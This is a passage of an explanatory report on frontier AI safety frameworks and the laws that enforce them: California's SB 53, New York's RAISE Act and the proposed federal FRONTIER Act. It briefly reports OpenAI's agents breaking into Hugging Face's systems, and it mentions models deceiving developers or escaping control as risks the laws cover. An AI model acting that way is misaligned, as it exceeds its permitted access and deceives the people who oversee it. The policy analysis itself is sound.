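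The timing of the changes suggests but doesn't prove that the companies were avoiding their own rules. Anthropic excluded more insiders from its security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard, and it removed the lower research threshold two weeks after saying it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had reached it. OpenAI announced its rewrite eleven days after finding that Astra might be Critical. A company trying to avoid an expensive rule would act at such moments, but so would an honest company that discovered the rule's faults when it first had to apply it. Anthropic had also begun work on its rewrite a year earlier, well before Opus 4.6 existed.

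Competition also can't explain why companies sometimes tightened their rules while the race continued. In August 2026, an accident and a written rule together led OpenAI to pause training for two weeks despite the pressure to keep up. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time it had paused any AI development over safety. In its announcement, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments that had made work on its new safeguards more urgent, and said it had stopped some research activity immediately after the incident. The other development was its finding about Astra, which required stronger safeguards under its existing framework. OpenAI told reporters, however, that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

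OpenAI has since said that the pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground to its rivals, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Its new framework should therefore provide better evidence about competition than any earlier revision, because OpenAI already knows how demanding its August monitoring is and can't easily say later that the rules proved unworkable. If the framework requires that monitoring only when other developers do the same, competition will be the most likely reason, whereas a firm requirement regardless of what rivals do would suggest that competition mattered less than OpenAI's critics expect.

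## Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

A developer that ignores a purely voluntary framework may be criticised but usually faces no legal penalty. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from 1 January 2027. Under both laws, developers still write their own frameworks, but the state can penalise those that don't follow them.

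Suppose a framework promises that filters will stop 95% of dangerous requests. If the framework is voluntary, the developer can settle for 80% and face only complaints. Under the California law, the developer has to meet 95% until it changes the number. If a regulator had written the rule, the developer couldn't change the number. The EU's AI Act is closer to a rule written by a regulator, because its duties apply even to companies that refuse the EU code.

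California chose this hybrid after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, and asked a group of experts for advice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The hybrid relies on developers, who know their models better than officials do and can update a test faster than a legislature can amend a statute, but it also lets them set the limits where it suits them.

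### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with $100 million in revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without being required to have a framework.

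A large developer must do the following:

1. Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and comply with it.
2. Review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.
3. Publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, with summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the part that outside evaluators played.
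4. Send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.
5. Tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident could soon kill or seriously injure someone.

The framework has to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and security for unreleased model weights. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, and the framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each one. A developer could probably satisfy the item on outside assessment by writing that it consults outsiders when it finds them useful. But if it makes a more specific promise in the framework, it has to keep it, even if the law didn't require the promise.

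A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

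The duty to report by the release date closes a gap in the voluntary pledges. A reporting delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break California law for any model above the computing threshold. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly for development or evaluation, but Google would have struggled to claim that exemption for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

The incident-reporting rules cover loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. Under that clause, OpenAI would have had to report its agents' break-in to Hugging Face's systems only if someone had been killed or injured. But a separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

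SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. They can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

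Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 3%.

Developers carry out much of what their frameworks promise out of public view, so the attorney general may depend on insiders. Staff who handle safety risks can report violations to the attorney general, and the developer may not retaliate. The legislature left out a more systematic check that was in an earlier draft. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, that draft would have required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow.

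### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally quite different from California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the text with California's.

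The table compares SB 53 with the amended Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the developer approaches ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Time to report most critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
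| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | None in the Act |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |

New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to carry out the Act, with large developers sharing the cost. The office can write rules and may make developers report or publish more than the Act requires. It could use this power to define the phrase "in detail", which would make it harder to publish a vague framework. But the Act doesn't clearly let the office decide how safe a model has to be.

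### Skipping a test next week

Suppose a large developer has promised in its framework that an outside laboratory will repeat its biology tests before every release. Four days before a planned launch, the laboratory says it needs three more weeks.

If the developer launches without the tests, it breaks its own framework and risks a penalty of up to $1 million. It must also publish its safety report by Friday and describe how far outsiders were involved. It risks a second penalty if it falsely claims in the report that it followed the framework, but disclosing that it skipped the tests would give the attorney general written evidence of the breach.

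The developer could instead delete the promise from its framework on Wednesday and launch on Friday. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to approve the change. The developer has 30 days to publish the new text and its justification, so the public might not see either until four weeks after the launch. The attorney general could argue that the old version remains in force until the developer publishes the new one, but the 30-day period suggests that a change can take effect first. Requiring developers to publish a change before relying on it would prevent this.

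If the developer dropped the tests to meet its launch date but justified the change by writing that its own tests were just as reliable, it could also be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Its internal emails might show the real reason, and the attorney general could seek them in a lawsuit.

SB 53 therefore removes most of the ways to get out of a commitment. A large developer must always have a framework, so it can't withdraw its framework altogether or let it lapse. It also can't legally ignore a promise that is still on its website. It can still rewrite the promise, but it must eventually disclose the change and give a reason.

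The penalty may be too small to deter a developer from breaking the law. If complying caused a three-week delay that cost the developer $60 million, even two maximum penalties would total only $2 million. The developer would have more to fear from a lawsuit that exposed its internal records, or from a court ruling that it had broken its safety commitments.

### Do developers promise less when the state can enforce it?

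Critics of the hybrid can argue that it encourages developers to promise as little as possible. Developers choose what goes in their frameworks, and each promise they add gives the attorney general another reason to sue but brings them no legal benefit. The law doesn't set a minimum standard, so a developer can satisfy it with vague or easy promises.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, is the best evidence for this argument. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements" and names it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI keeps its more demanding practices in its older Preparedness Framework. For example, the promise to halt development of Critical models appears there but not in the Frontier Governance Framework.

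Some other parts of the legal document are loose too. OpenAI "may" ask outside experts for input and will estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The document lists harmful manipulation as a risk but defines no tiers for it, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory".

That wording affects the Midas Project's accusation about the tiers missing from OpenAI's reports on GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Even if OpenAI promised only to assign the tiers, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of its assessment results, and a tier seems to be a result. OpenAI could reply that a summary needn't include everything, or that using tiers wasn't practicable. The accusation has no legal force unless the attorney general takes it up.

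But the legal document is broader than the voluntary one in some ways. It uses SB 53's threshold for harm, which is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework no longer covers persuasion. Legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to address more kinds of harm, though with softer promises.

Anthropic also says, in version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but that it will use separate documents for any that go further or differ. It uses "catastrophic risk" to mean dangers such as threats to human existence, and it deals with SB 53's much lower threshold in a separate compliance framework. Anthropic says this keeps the policy focused on the most serious risks, which is a reasonable aim, but someone who reads only the policy can't tell which of its promises California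 could enforce.

The evidence suggests that developers keep their most demanding promises out of the document the state can enforce, but it does not show that they promised less overall. OpenAI published its legal document without withdrawing the Preparedness Framework. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The timing looks suspicious, but Anthropic had begun working on the change seven months before Newsom signed the bill.

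That separation may not fully protect them. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document describes it. If OpenAI announced that it had halted work on a Critical model but secretly continued, the attorney general could sue, even though the promise to halt appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The attorney general might also argue that the Preparedness Framework is a framework under SB 53, since the legal definition covers any documented procedures for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI would answer that it has named a different document as its framework, and it is unclear which side a court would favour.

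### A thin text that binds

Defenders of the hybrid can reply that a short list of enforceable promises may be worth more than a long list of optional ones. Suppose a developer makes ten voluntary promises. It would keep seven without enforcement because they are easy, but it abandons the other three when they become burdensome. A legal framework containing those seven and one of the other three does more for safety than the voluntary list, provided the law is strong enough to make the developer keep the eighth promise. If the framework contains only the seven easy promises, enforcement changes very little.

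In its legal document, OpenAI makes at least one promise that could become expensive, which is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until it has added enough protection. OpenAI decides what is acceptable, which weakens the promise considerably. However, it also promises to document why it considers the risk acceptable and the conditions under which that reasoning might stop holding. An investigator could check whether this documentation exists and matches what staff knew at the time.

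The reply works best if developers also keep their voluntary frameworks. If OpenAI abandoned the Preparedness Framework and relied on its legal document instead, the public would lose a promise to halt development and be left with a set of tiers that are still partly exploratory. Lawmakers could reduce that danger by requiring more in the legal document.

### Mandatory audits in Congress

US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, tried to add outside audits in 2026. Their first attempt, a draft of the Great American AI Act, came out on 4 June. It would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers and frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

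House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the freeze could have overridden state laws on frontier developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups.

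On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with two more sponsors from each party. It keeps the duty to write and follow a framework but requires the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the framework's contents. Those requirements would address much of the concern that developers promise too little. The bill also covers some developers that California's law leaves out, because it considers their AI spending as well as their revenue.

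Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their protections were good enough.

This would end the developer's power to refuse a review, limit access or avoid a second review. The developer would still choose and pay its reviewers, the arrangement that produced so many false reports in Gujarat, but the bill has some protections against leniency. Pay for the yearly audit can't depend on the result. The verifier must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't use an early copy to get a finding removed. A verifier also loses its licence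 if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The threat of losing a licence, like the fear of losing a good reputation, is a weaker deterrent to leniency about rare catastrophes.

The penalties are much higher than California's, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. If a court treated the skipped biology tests in the example as a continuing violation, the maximum penalty would match the $60 million cost of delay after 60 days. The commerce secretary could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

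In remarks published by Capitol Releases, Obernolte argues that the bill would protect Americans while giving developers clear rules. The bill also allows for the shortage of qualified reviewers, since developers wouldn't need a verifier until a year after the government had licensed one able to take them on.

One weakness of the bill is that verifiers would judge protection acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $500 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $100 billion.

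Another objection is that the bill would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Much of SB 53 would survive in federal form, and state attorneys general could sue under the new law if they opted in. But the bill's ban on false statements covers only what a developer knowingly misstates in its report on a model. California's broader ban, which can cover claims about a voluntary framework, might disappear. States also could not go further if the federal rules proved too weak. The advocacy group ARI took a mixed view in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

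### Why the bills stalled

Disagreement over state laws is probably the main reason Congress has passed none of these bills. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House later argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports. A bill that leaves state laws in place would struggle to get White House support, while one that overrides them would lose the support of people who see them as the only protection in force.

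Trump also warned of "50 discordant" state laws. This concern is fair for AI law in general but weak for the frontier laws in California and New York, which use the same definitions and mostly the same wording. A developer that met New York's deadline for reporting an incident would also meet California's. The concern would be stronger if other states wrote different rules, and FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a frontier safety bill passed in Illinois shortly before the June draft.

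In September, senators took up a draft bill that would also override state AI laws in exchange for federal rules. The draft would require AI companies to take reasonable care to avoid harm and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The FRONTIER Act went to House committees the day it was introduced and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. Congress had little time left to pass it, because unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January.

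By early December 2026, Congress had not preempted SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Trump's order can't repeal a state law, but it could lead to a court ruling against one. Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Any such standard will need approval from Trump, who wants to minimize the burden on AI companies, unless Democrats can win enough Republican votes to override a veto.
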